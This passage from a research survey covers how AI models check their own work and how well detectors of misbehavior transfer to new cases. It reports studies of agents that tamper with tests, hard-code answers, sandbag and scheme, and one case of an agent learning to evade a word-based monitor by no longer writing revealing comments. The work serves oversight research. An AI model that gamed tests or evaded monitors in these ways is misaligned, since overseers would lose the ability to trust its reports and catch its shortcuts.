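The models got better at judging answers in all four subjects, although none of them trained on judging. But when a model judges its own answers, the test gets easier as the model improves, because more of the answers are correct. If the judging score is plain accuracy, as it seems to be, then accepting every answer would score 56.0 in mathematics before reinforcement learning and 77.7 after it. The model's judgments beat that strategy by 16.9 points before training and 3.5 points after. On instruction following, the trained model scored 3.5 points lower than it would have by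 accepting every answer. Its advantage over the better constant strategy (accepting every answer or rejecting every answer) grew only in science. Chen and colleagues' fixed set of solutions avoids this problem.

Performance at judging the reasoning improved in two subjects and got worse in the other two. A plausible explanation for the drop on instruction following is that a model may plan in its reasoning to write exactly three bullet points but then write four in its final output. A judge that reads only the reasoning would approve the correct plan and miss the error. An overseer that reads a coding agent's plan but not its edits could be misled in the same way.

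The largest side effect came from training a fifth copy to use tools over several turns, which raised its average score for judging reasoning on the four benchmarks from 83.3 to 91.1. Better problem-solving can't explain most of this gain, since the copy's mathematics score rose only from 56.0 to 57.6. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes the gain to practice at interpreting the results of each action before choosing the next. Whether task training improves error detection may therefore depend more on whether the task requires checking than on how skilled the model becomes.

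A sixth copy, trained on all five subjects at once, solved problems about as well as a merger of the specialists, but its score for judging reasoning fell to 58.1 on average and to 27.5 on instruction following. More than 90% of its outputs on the instruction-following benchmark were correct, so a score this far below 50 suggests that the model was rejecting most of its own reasoning. The study also counts an unreadable verdict as a rejection. The fall could therefore come from a shifted cut-off or broken formatting, and the model may still be largely able to tell good reasoning from bad.

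There is little published data on much larger models. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters and notes the same asymmetry, that advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own solutions, but it gives no checking accuracies. It also isn't an independent replication, because three of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan, the company that developed the model.

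### The effect of checking on solving

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training a model to check makes it better at solving. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average response length in tokens (short pieces of text).

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
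| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models that had earned no reward for solving did about as well as models trained to solve, and wrote much shorter solutions. This is strong positive transfer only if solver training greatly improved the models. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much solver training helped, and the voting experiment suggests that at least the smallest model gained little from it.

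*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) includes the missing comparison for a stronger model. Training Qwen3-8B to check solutions and explain its verdicts changed its own accuracy from 77% to 78% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66% to 68% on the 2025 edition. The researchers call the scores statistically similar. Detection training did not lower this model's accuracy on the task, but there is no clear sign that it helped.

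Checker training may still change how a model solves problems. Chen and colleagues took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into them, and asked their models to continue. The checker-trained model recovered from the mistakes significantly more often than the untrained model, while the solver-trained model did only slightly better than the untrained one. The researchers think this also explains the checker-trained model's shorter solutions, because a model that can spot real errors does less needless double-checking. Part of the difference in length may simply be because reinforcement learning on solving often makes responses longer.

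### Earlier joint designs

Researchers combined solving and checking well before these experiments. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models on grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labeled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict these labels. They also kept training the verifier on the solver's language-modeling objective, which is to predict the next piece of text.

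Here checking was the main task, with language modeling as an auxiliary loss. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier without the auxiliary loss and found that including it was "a strict improvement". This comparison of joint and checking-only training is good evidence that an objective related to solving can help a checker. It doesn't test whether checking helps solving, because the solver was a separate network, kept apart to prevent it from overfitting.

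Their other results suggest that a verifier can be useful without re-solving the problem. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and the researchers suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. The labels allow this, since a solution with flawed reasoning counts as correct if it reaches the right answer.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained one network to write both solutions and verdicts. Their generative verifier answers "Is the answer correct?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". The main training objective was checking solutions, and the loss also included a weighted term for writing correct ones. The researchers expected training on each task to improve the other, as multi-task theory predicts for closely related objectives.

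When their verifier chose among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems answered correctly rose from 73% to 93.4%. This gain shows the value of a good verifier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the joint loss, because the verifier also benefited from written reasoning and from averaging 32 verdicts per solution.

### Mixed, staged and alternating schedules

Developers who want one model to both solve problems and check solutions must decide when to train each skill. Chen and colleagues compared training on solving alone with three schedules that train both. The mixed schedule uses both objectives in every step. The staged schedule uses 400 steps of checking followed by 600 of solving. The alternating schedule trains the model on solving for several steps, then on judging the solutions it has just produced. The table gives average solving accuracy on the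 six benchmarks.

| Schedule | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Mixed in each step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Checking, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between the solving and checking objectives did best at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, alternating gained 1.4 points over training on solving alone, while mixing lost 1.7, so whether checking helps or hurts task performance appears to depend on the schedule. Chen and colleagues argue that the solving objective dominates when both objectives share every step. That could explain why mixing helps little, but not why it would hurt.

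The first-order theory predicts almost no difference between mixing and alternating. If a small step of size $r$ on the solving loss precedes one on the checking loss with weight $w$, the total change in the weights is approximately

$$-r\,g_t - r w\,g_d + r^2 w\,H_d\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ and $g_d$ are the two gradients at the start and $H_d$ is the curvature of the checking loss. A mixed step makes the same change without the last term, which is tiny when $r$ is small. A schedule can still matter by changing how much each objective counts. Common optimizers rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so a weak checking gradient can have more influence in a phase of its own than when a stronger solving gradient is added to it. In that case, a larger weight on checking might give the mixed schedule the same benefit.

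Another reason for caution is that most of the loss from mixing at 7 billion parameters came from two small competition sets. Accuracy fell from 65.3% to 59.2% on AMC and from 18.1% to 9.8% on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as a benchmark with 500. On the three larger benchmarks (Minerva, OlympiadBench and MATH500), the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% with solving alone, 46.2% with mixing, 46.3% with the staged schedule and 46.0% with alternation. Adding checking raised accuracy by about 1.5 points on these benchmarks, and the schedule made hardly any difference.

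Mixing solving and checking in training can also work well outside mathematics. *V1* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coding problems, with both tasks in every step. For checking, the model compared two of its own programs and scored both, and test results supplied the correct labels. Compared with reinforcement learning on solving alone, joint training raised the accuracy of single answers by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. The joint model had fewer solving attempts to learn from, because both models were limited to eight outputs per problem and it used half of its outputs for checking.

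The training only worked with a carefully designed reward. Let $v$ be the checker's score for a program, between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. With a reward of $1 - |v - y|$, the checker learned to score everything 0.5, which always earns 0.5. *V1* therefore gives no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of $y$, so an uncertain checker earns nothing by giving a score near 0.5.

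The other failure damaged the solver. When the checker trained on pairs of wrong programs, the model could drift into writing empty programs, because they are very easy to recognize as wrong. The researchers prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. When the same model solves, checks and produces its own training examples, a detection objective can harm task performance by rewarding work that is easy to judge, which is a different problem from conflicting gradients.

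Training the checker on fresh examples also helped. In an ablation, *V1* trained the checker on programs that the original model had written before training began. This produced a worse model on every benchmark than training the checker on the model's latest programs. Alternation has the same advantage, because each checking phase uses solutions from the solving phase just before it. Training an overseer once on an old agent's mistakes loses this advantage.

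During training, the LongCat developers started a checking phase whenever the model's problem-solving stopped improving, and concentrated it on difficult problems. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* credits this with faster learning and better problem-solving, but gives no figures for the effect.

All these systems rewarded solutions based on known answers or tests. If the reward comes from the model's own verdict instead, the shared weights can drift until the model approves nearly everything, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls always-yes collapse.

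Alternation is a reasonable first choice for a developer, and a tuned mixture is worth comparing with it. The evidence for alternation is limited to mathematics and to models of at most 7 billion parameters. The benchmark averages above cover only solving, so they don't show which schedule produces the best checker.

### Recognizing facts before recalling them

In the mathematics experiments, models often learned to solve problems without learning to check solutions, but with facts, models learn to check before they learn to recall. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. It tested recall by asking for the cure, and checking ability by asking whether a proposed cure was right. The training data contained neither kind of question.

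Every model learned to check a proposed answer reliably before it could recall that answer itself. Davidson and colleagues averaged accuracy on true and false proposals, so a model that accepted everything would score only 50%, and a tendency to say yes can't explain the result. They suggest that checking is easier because the model only has to choose between two verdicts, whereas recall requires it to pick the right words from its whole vocabulary.

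When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while checking declined more slowly and leveled off higher. A test of recall alone would therefore underestimate how well such a model could still detect errors.

Large commercial models show a similar gap on real facts that receive moderate coverage. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When given proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Greater reasoning effort made it more likely to accept both true and false scores, but did not improve its checking overall.

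These results are clear evidence that a model can learn to detect errors as a side effect of training on the task alone, but they probably don't carry over to reasoning. A model can use the same stored association to recall a fact and to recognize it. A mathematical solution may be new to the model, so to check it, the model has to find the mistake or work out the answer itself. Detecting misbehavior can require both recall and reasoning, for example when an overseer must know a rule and also infer from a long command log that an agent broke it.

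Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training the models. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The researchers point out that the new data included no statement that the old answer was false. They found a milder version of the problem in commercial models, which were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

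An overseer could fail in the same way when a developer changes a safety rule. Suppose agents were once allowed to edit test files and no longer are. An overseer fine-tuned only on statements of the new rule might recite it correctly and still approve an edit to a test file. The developer should test the overseer on such edits, and may need to train it on examples labeled as violations.

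## Training on one kind of misbehavior and testing on others

A developer can label only misbehavior that someone has already caught or imagined, so it matters whether a detection objective also teaches an overseer to recognize other kinds. Several studies from 2026 trained a detector on one kind of misbehavior and tested it on another. Their results ranged from almost perfect transfer to scores well below chance. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as misbehavior and whether they measured ranking or performance at a fixed cut-off.

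### Attempted and successful shortcuts

The narrowest version of this test changes only whether a shortcut has to succeed to count as misbehavior. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 coding runs from Qwen3-8B, in each of which the model wrote code and saw test results for up to three rounds. They used the two labels described earlier to train each detector twice, once to flag every attempt and once to flag only successful exploits. The table shows results for four detectors that read a model's internal states, on problems where the agent could edit the tests.

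| Training label | AUROC, successful exploits | AUROC, attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits | 0.882–0.987 | 0.133–0.650 |
| Attempts | 0.721–0.819 | 0.962–0.998 |

An AUROC of 0.133 means the detector usually scores an honest run as more suspicious than an attempted shortcut. The detectors trained on attempts do worse in the first column partly because that column counts failed attempts as clean, so ranking those attempts highly lowers the score.

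A detector can do worse than guessing if, for example, it can tell only whether a run ended with a finished program.

| | Honest | Successful exploit | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished program | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| No finished program | 10 | 0 | 20 |

A detector trained on successful exploits scores each run by the share of similar runs that were successful exploits, which is $5/70 = 7\%$ for finished programs and 0% for unfinished ones. Most honest runs are finished and most attempts aren't, so the detector tends to score honest runs higher than attempts, and its AUROC for attempts is only 0.24. Testing only on successful exploits would hide this problem, because the AUROC for those is 0.66. A detector trained on attempts gives finished programs a score of $10/70 = 14\%$ and unfinished ones $20/30 = 67\%$, which raises the AUROC for attempts to 0.76.

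In many failed attempts in the real data, the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution, as in the bottom row. An early version of the labels counted about 4,000 of these runs as clean. Two detectors trained on those labels ranked such runs as less suspicious than honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20.

A shortage of examples could also explain the main result. Of the successful exploits in the training data, 97.6% came from problems where the agent could not edit the tests, so detectors trained on successes had few examples of successful tampering. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with editable tests, and matched the number of positive examples. This control compared their own detector, which reads the agent's coding states, with a self-report probe. The probe read the model's state after the model had processed the final files,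 the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed answer of "Yes".

| Positive training examples | AUROC for attempts, coding states | AUROC for attempts, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,003 attempts | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| 294 attempts | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| 294 successful exploits | 0.435 | 0.177 |
| 294 successful exploits, failed attempts left out | 0.509 | 0.648 |

The choice of label made a large difference even with equal numbers of positives. Leaving failed attempts out of the training data helped much less than labeling them as misbehavior. Detectors trained on successful exploits could tell them from honest passes (0.85 and 0.93), but one ranked failed attempts about the same as honest failures (0.47) and the other ranked them far lower (0.16).

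The figures for successful exploits are less certain than those for attempts because the test set had only 333 successes on 20 problems, compared with 2,478 attempts on 155 problems. Three problems supplied 80% of the successes. The reversal also appeared in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where detectors scored 0.45 to 0.70 on attempts after training on successes and 0.84 to 0.995 after training on attempts.

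When the agent could not edit the tests, training on successes lowered most detectors' scores for distinguishing failed attempts from honest failures by only 0.05 to 0.15, and two detectors' scores barely fell. About 79% of the shortcuts in that training data succeeded, compared with 3% where the tests were editable, so labeling by success meant that far fewer shortcuts were marked as clean. A developer can't count on such a high success rate, so it is safer to label what the agent did and record separately whether it worked.

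The detectors did transfer to a more neutral prompt. Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to pass "by any means necessary" but still let the agent edit the tests. The agent took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs, about as often as before, and detectors trained on the original runs had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on the new ones.

### From test tampering to hard-coded answers

Jiang and colleagues also changed the type of shortcut between training and evaluation. They trained detectors on runs where the agent could edit the tests, then evaluated them on problems where the tests were read-only. In their test set, 98% of the shortcuts on problems with editable tests modified those tests. When the tests were read-only, the agent had to cheat in the solution itself, for example by printing the expected outputs.

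| How the detector combines scores across tokens | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.962 | 0.592 |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 0.990 | 0.671 |
| Plain average | 0.963 | 0.785 |
| Average of the eight highest scores | 0.980 | 0.959 |

All four detectors used the same labels and read the same internal states, yet one transferred well and another barely beat chance. The detector that did best on familiar shortcuts was among the worst on new ones, so its score on test tampering would have been a poor reason to choose it. Adding read-only runs to the training data raised every detector to at least 0.995 on read-only problems and lowered scores on editable ones by at most 0.016. Training on both kinds of shortcut was therefore much more reliable than training on one and relying on transfer to the other.

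Deception probes show a similar gap between what a network represents and what a detector learns to use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on other data scored 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A probe trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869 using just 100 dimensions of the internal states. The internal states contained the relevant information, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't separate the new cases.

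Narrower labels can help when the developer knows what to look for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes for 16 types of deception on synthetic examples. The probe for a given type beat a general one for 12 types but was among the three best probes for only eight types, so the categories people use don't closely match what probes learn.

### Safety violations, sycophancy and specification gaming

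Yang and colleagues tested transfer between broader categories of misbehavior. Their benchmark has 3,010 examples in three groups: safety and permission violations (such as insecure code), sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task or its evaluation.

Twelve proprietary and ten open models, used as monitors without extra training, made different errors on different categories of misbehavior. They missed safety violations least often. They missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms about it, perhaps because a misleading hint can influence an answer without leaving one obvious passage to point to. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the best at balancing misses against false alarms.

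The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to give true-or-false verdicts. The full training set had 153,581 examples of the first two categories and their benign counterparts, but none of specification gaming. Training only on safety violations in code cut the miss rate on that category from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03, but raised the miss rate on specification gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the full set still left that miss rate at 0.70. Training on sycophancy in question answering lowered misses in almost every category, but false alarm rates rose to between 0.64 and 0.93.

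Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps mainly with the kinds of misbehavior in the training data. The miss rates alone can't establish this, because a monitor can miss more misbehavior by flagging less overall.

### Shifted thresholds and lost ability

The same experiments on Qwen3-8B make it possible to examine both explanations, because Yang and colleagues report misses alongside false alarms. If a monitor's underlying scores for gamed and benign responses follow normal curves of equal width, one pair of error rates is enough to estimate its AUROC. With $h$ the share of misbehavior flagged, $f$ the false alarm rate and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution,

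$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The table applies this to specification gaming in code. Accuracy assumes equal numbers of gamed and benign responses.

| Training data | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 0.466 | 55% | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy, question answering | 0.152 | 0.790 | 53% | 0.56 |
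| Safety violations, code | 0.899 | 0.010 | 55% | 0.77 |
| Safety violations, question answering | 0.443 | 0.191 | 68% | 0.76 |
| All training data | 0.779 | 0.007 | 61% | 0.88 |

Training on sycophancy, the case discussed earlier, seems only to have made the monitor flag more. Training on all the data made it flag less and nearly doubled its miss rate, but its flags became much better at separating gamed code from benign code. The untuned model flagged gamed code only 1.2 times as often as benign code, while the model trained on all the data flagged gamed code about 32 times as often as benign code. The higher miss rate is therefore poor evidence that the monitor lost ability, and the monitor may well have improved.

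The clearest gain came from training on safety violations in question answering, which cut false alarms on gamed code by more than half and left misses almost unchanged. On specification gaming in question answering, it lowered the miss rate from 0.372 to 0.351 and the false alarm rate from 0.128 to 0.019. Changing a threshold alone can't lower both rates, so this looks like real transfer, although it comes from a single training run.

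The estimated AUROCs are rough. The benchmark has 438 benign responses for specification gaming, so a false alarm rate of 0.007 means at most three false alarms. Even if the true rate were 0.02, the estimated AUROC for the model trained on all data would be 0.82. The assumption about normal curves is a larger concern, and it can't be tested with the published verdicts.

Researchers could avoid the assumption by recording the probability that the monitor assigns to "true" before it gives a verdict. This would give them a score for every response, so they could measure AUROC directly. If ranking improved while misses rose, a developer could lower the cut-off, and would need only benign examples from the new setting to choose one with a tolerable false alarm rate. If ranking got worse, changing the cut-off would not repair it.

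Changing the prompt can also move the threshold. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a few labeled examples in its prompt, its overall miss rate fell from 0.36 to 0.18 while false alarms rose from 0.32 to 0.48. Accuracy barely changed, from 66% to 67%.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the cut-off was set for a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. On unfamiliar deception data, the five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 and caught less than 8% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate.

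### Monitors that generalized

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, did measure ranking. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer whether a response was reward hacking, and used the relative probabilities of "YES" and "NO" as its score. They trained on five collections of examples and tested on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn and using three random seeds for each.

| Held-out collection | AUROC before | AUROC after |
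|---|---|---|
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT (agents on software and research tasks) | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles with editable tests) | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE (coding agents) | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski (deceptive shortcuts) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks with a flawed metric) | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Detection improved on five of the six unfamiliar collections, which is better evidence of transfer than a lower miss rate would be. The average gain was 0.036, but without Jozdien the average change is slightly negative because of the large drop on School of Reward Hacks. A shifted threshold can't explain that drop.

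Performance fell further when the response format also changed. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as sycophancy scored 0.999 on new questions of the same kind, but its AUROC on open-ended responses fell from 0.783 to 0.492. Training on open-ended responses lowered the score on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445. These tests changed both the kind of misbehavior and the format, so they don't show which caused the drops.

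Fine-tuning also made some wrong predictions much more confident. The average negative log-likelihood on the held-out collections, which heavily penalizes confident errors, rose from 0.550 to 1.373 even as ranking improved. A developer should therefore choose a new cut-off for each new source. Using a stronger general-purpose model may be simpler, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 0.951 on the same collections without fine-tuning, compared with 0.895 for the fine-tuned model.

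Transfer may be better between exploits that fool an overseer in similar ways. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained detectors on the internal states of a reward model. Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on needlessly long answers, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from gaming of code tests gave AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. Sycophancy and needless length both exploit how a reward model scores writing style, which might explain the difference.

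Synthetic misbehavior can also help develop a monitor. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 artificial agent runs, half of which showed scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that the developer doesn't want). They used these runs to choose prompts for monitors, then tested the monitors on 7,500 more realistic runs in which agents executed real code. The monitors generalized to these runs. A simple search over prompts did as well as heavier optimization, and further optimization led to overfitting.

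This is encouraging, but only the prompts changed, so the monitors kept all their general ability, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite some of it. Storf and colleagues also excluded runs in which an agent received a harmful side task but didn't complete it, which were about 49% of the runs with such a task. Their results therefore provide little evidence about failed attempts, which Jiang and colleagues' detectors misclassified after training on successes.

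A poor transfer score sometimes means the test case lacked evidence of the misbehavior. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a probe for lies on models with hidden goals, including one that underperformed in mathematics. The probe's AUROC for that model was 0.626 when the researchers asked the model about its goal with no earlier conversation, and 0.927 when the previous turn had triggered the behavior. For misbehavior that nobody has labeled, *Hodoscope* (2026) shows people actions that are unusually common in one group of agents.

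### A detector as a training penalty

Using a detector to train an agent tests generalization in another way, because the agent's behavior changes while the detector stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on problems with read-only tests. The reward was

$$R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

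Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on new problems were cheating. With the researchers' detector and $\lambda$ set to 2 or 10, the share fell to 1–5%. As a share of all tries, honest passes rose from 5–8% to 27–32%, and honest passes that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

A weak penalty did not prevent cheating, even with an accurate detector. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the detector's average score was 0.88 for cheating solutions that passed and 0.16 for solutions that failed. The average rewards were therefore $1 - 0.44 = 0.56$ and $-0.08$, so cheating still got a higher reward than failing, and 81% of passing solutions cheated. At $\lambda = 10$, the same scores would give rewards of −7.8 and −1.6, so an honest failure would get a higher reward than cheating.

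The agent also learned to evade a detector based on word frequencies. By step 240, that detector's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, largely because the agent had stopped writing comments that revealed its shortcuts. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions during training. The detector based on internal states, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

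Labeling errors mattered here too. Jiang and colleagues trained one self-report probe on the early labels and another on corrected labels, which counted an additional 4.8% of all runs as shortcuts. When used as penalties with $\lambda = 10$, both probes kept cheating near zero late in training, but honest passes averaged 6.2% of tries with the first probe and 26.2% with the second. The first probe had started to give honest code high scores, so the penalty for a correct solution could exceed the reward. By step 360, about 90% of the agent's submissions under that probe were empty.

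## Comparing models: whether better solvers are better judges

The experiments above changed a model's training and measured the effect. It takes less compute to measure how well existing models solve problems and judge answers, then check whether the two abilities are correlated. They usually are across models, but the correlation is much weaker on individual problems and unreliable for safety judgments.

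### The solve-to-judge gap

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (college-level questions), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). As judges, the models saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to pick the better one, so guessing would score 50%. Better solvers were generally better judges, with a correlation of about 0.90 between the models' average solving and judging accuracies, calculated from the published figures. But this was not always true. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 59.6% of the GPQA problems and had a judging accuracy of 46.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 32.0% but had a judging accuracy of 51.0%.

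Sun and colleagues then put the correct answer in the prompt. Average judging accuracy rose for every model, for example from 60.0% to 82.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They conclude that solving ability limits judging ability, and that judging accuracy converges at around 95% once the model has the answer. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because the 32-billion-parameter models reached 93–97% but the 7-billion-parameter models reached only 83–92%.

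To study individual problems, let $s=1$ mean that the model solves a problem and $j=1$ that it judges the pair of answers correctly. The measure of interest is

$$P(j=1 \mid s=1),$$

the share of solved problems that the model also judges correctly. If a model solves 50 problems and judges 35 of those correctly, the share is 70%. The remaining 30%, $P(j=0 \mid s=1)$, is the solve-to-judge gap. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap ranged from 13.9% for the best model to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge that guessed would have a gap of 50%.

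In one problem, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of $y = 3f(2x)+1$, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point on $y=f(x)$. Substituting gives $f(8)=2$, so the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this problem correctly, but as a judge it preferred an answer of 4, which came from halving the x-coordinate instead of doubling it.

The gap alone doesn't show whether being able to solve a problem helps a model judge it. That requires the judging accuracy on unsolved problems, which follows from

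$$P(j=1) = P(s=1)\,P(j=1\mid s=1) + P(s=0)\,P(j=1\mid s=0).$$

The last column below comes from this formula.

| Model and benchmark | Problems solved | Judged correctly, if solved | Judged correctly, if not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 52.7% | 66.3% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 32.0% | 55.5% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 72.7% | 75.5% | 59% |
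| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, MATH | 74.8% | 74.7% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, GPQA | 46.1% | 62.7% | 51% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the models judged better on problems they could solve. On MATH, the smaller model judged solved and unsolved problems about equally well, so its 34% gap there is its ordinary error rate. With the correct answer in the prompt, the same model judged 94.1% of MATH pairs correctly. It can evidently use a correct answer, but often fails to work one out while judging. Sun and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when told to judge.

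Judging also involves more than one skill. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small judges, and Phi-4, the best at marking answers right or wrong, ranked only ninth at scoring conversations for quality. The judges were given the reference answer, so the study doesn't test whether being able to solve a problem helps a model judge it.

### Agreement question by question

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models mark single answers as correct or incorrect. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. Each model also seemed to judge far better on questions it could answer itself. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.8% on those questions and 32.7% on the rest.

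Much of that difference may come from the metric, because F1 treats "correct" as the positive class and questions that the judge can answer tend to be easier for other models too. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct in the first group and 20% in the second. A judge that accepts everything would then have F1 scores of 89% and 33%. All 11 judges leaned toward accepting answers. On average, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 points higher than the share that was correct.

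Lin and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly, controlling for whether the judged answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that judging is largely independent of answering, but that conclusion is too strong. Suppose a judge can answer half the questions, and judges answers correctly on 85% of those but only 60% of the others. The correlation is only 0.28, yet a 25-point difference would matter a great deal in practice.

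How closely checking ability tracks solving ability also depends on how hard the problem is. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and checkers. They averaged each checker's accuracy on right solutions with its accuracy on wrong ones, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving and checking was above 0.9. On hard problems, better solvers were barely better checkers, and in mathematics checking accuracy leveled off at around 65%.

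Detection also depended on which model wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models often carry a mistake through a consistent argument. An unchanged overseer's detection rate can therefore fall as the agent it watches improves.

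### Commit-first judging

If judges often fail to work out an answer, an obvious remedy is to have them answer first. Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, which raised the correlation between answering and judging by about 0.35 on average. Some increase is almost automatic, since a judge that compares answers with its own will be right mainly when its own is right. On MMLU-Pro, providing the reference improved judging only for models that could answer more than half the questions.

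*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that using the judge's own answers as the answer key also inflates the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same provider, because they tend to share the judge's wrong answers.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested a strict version of commit-first judging on code. The judge writes its own solution before it sees the candidate, and the evaluator accepts the candidate only if the two match. A generator model wrote 96 candidate programs per run, in 12 rounds of eight. After each round, the search used the two candidates with the best combined score from visible tests and the judge to seed the next. Gozel counted a candidate as a false success if it scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

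| Task and judge | Judge's own attempts correct | False successes, ordinary judging | False successes, commit-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Merging intervals, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 3 | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

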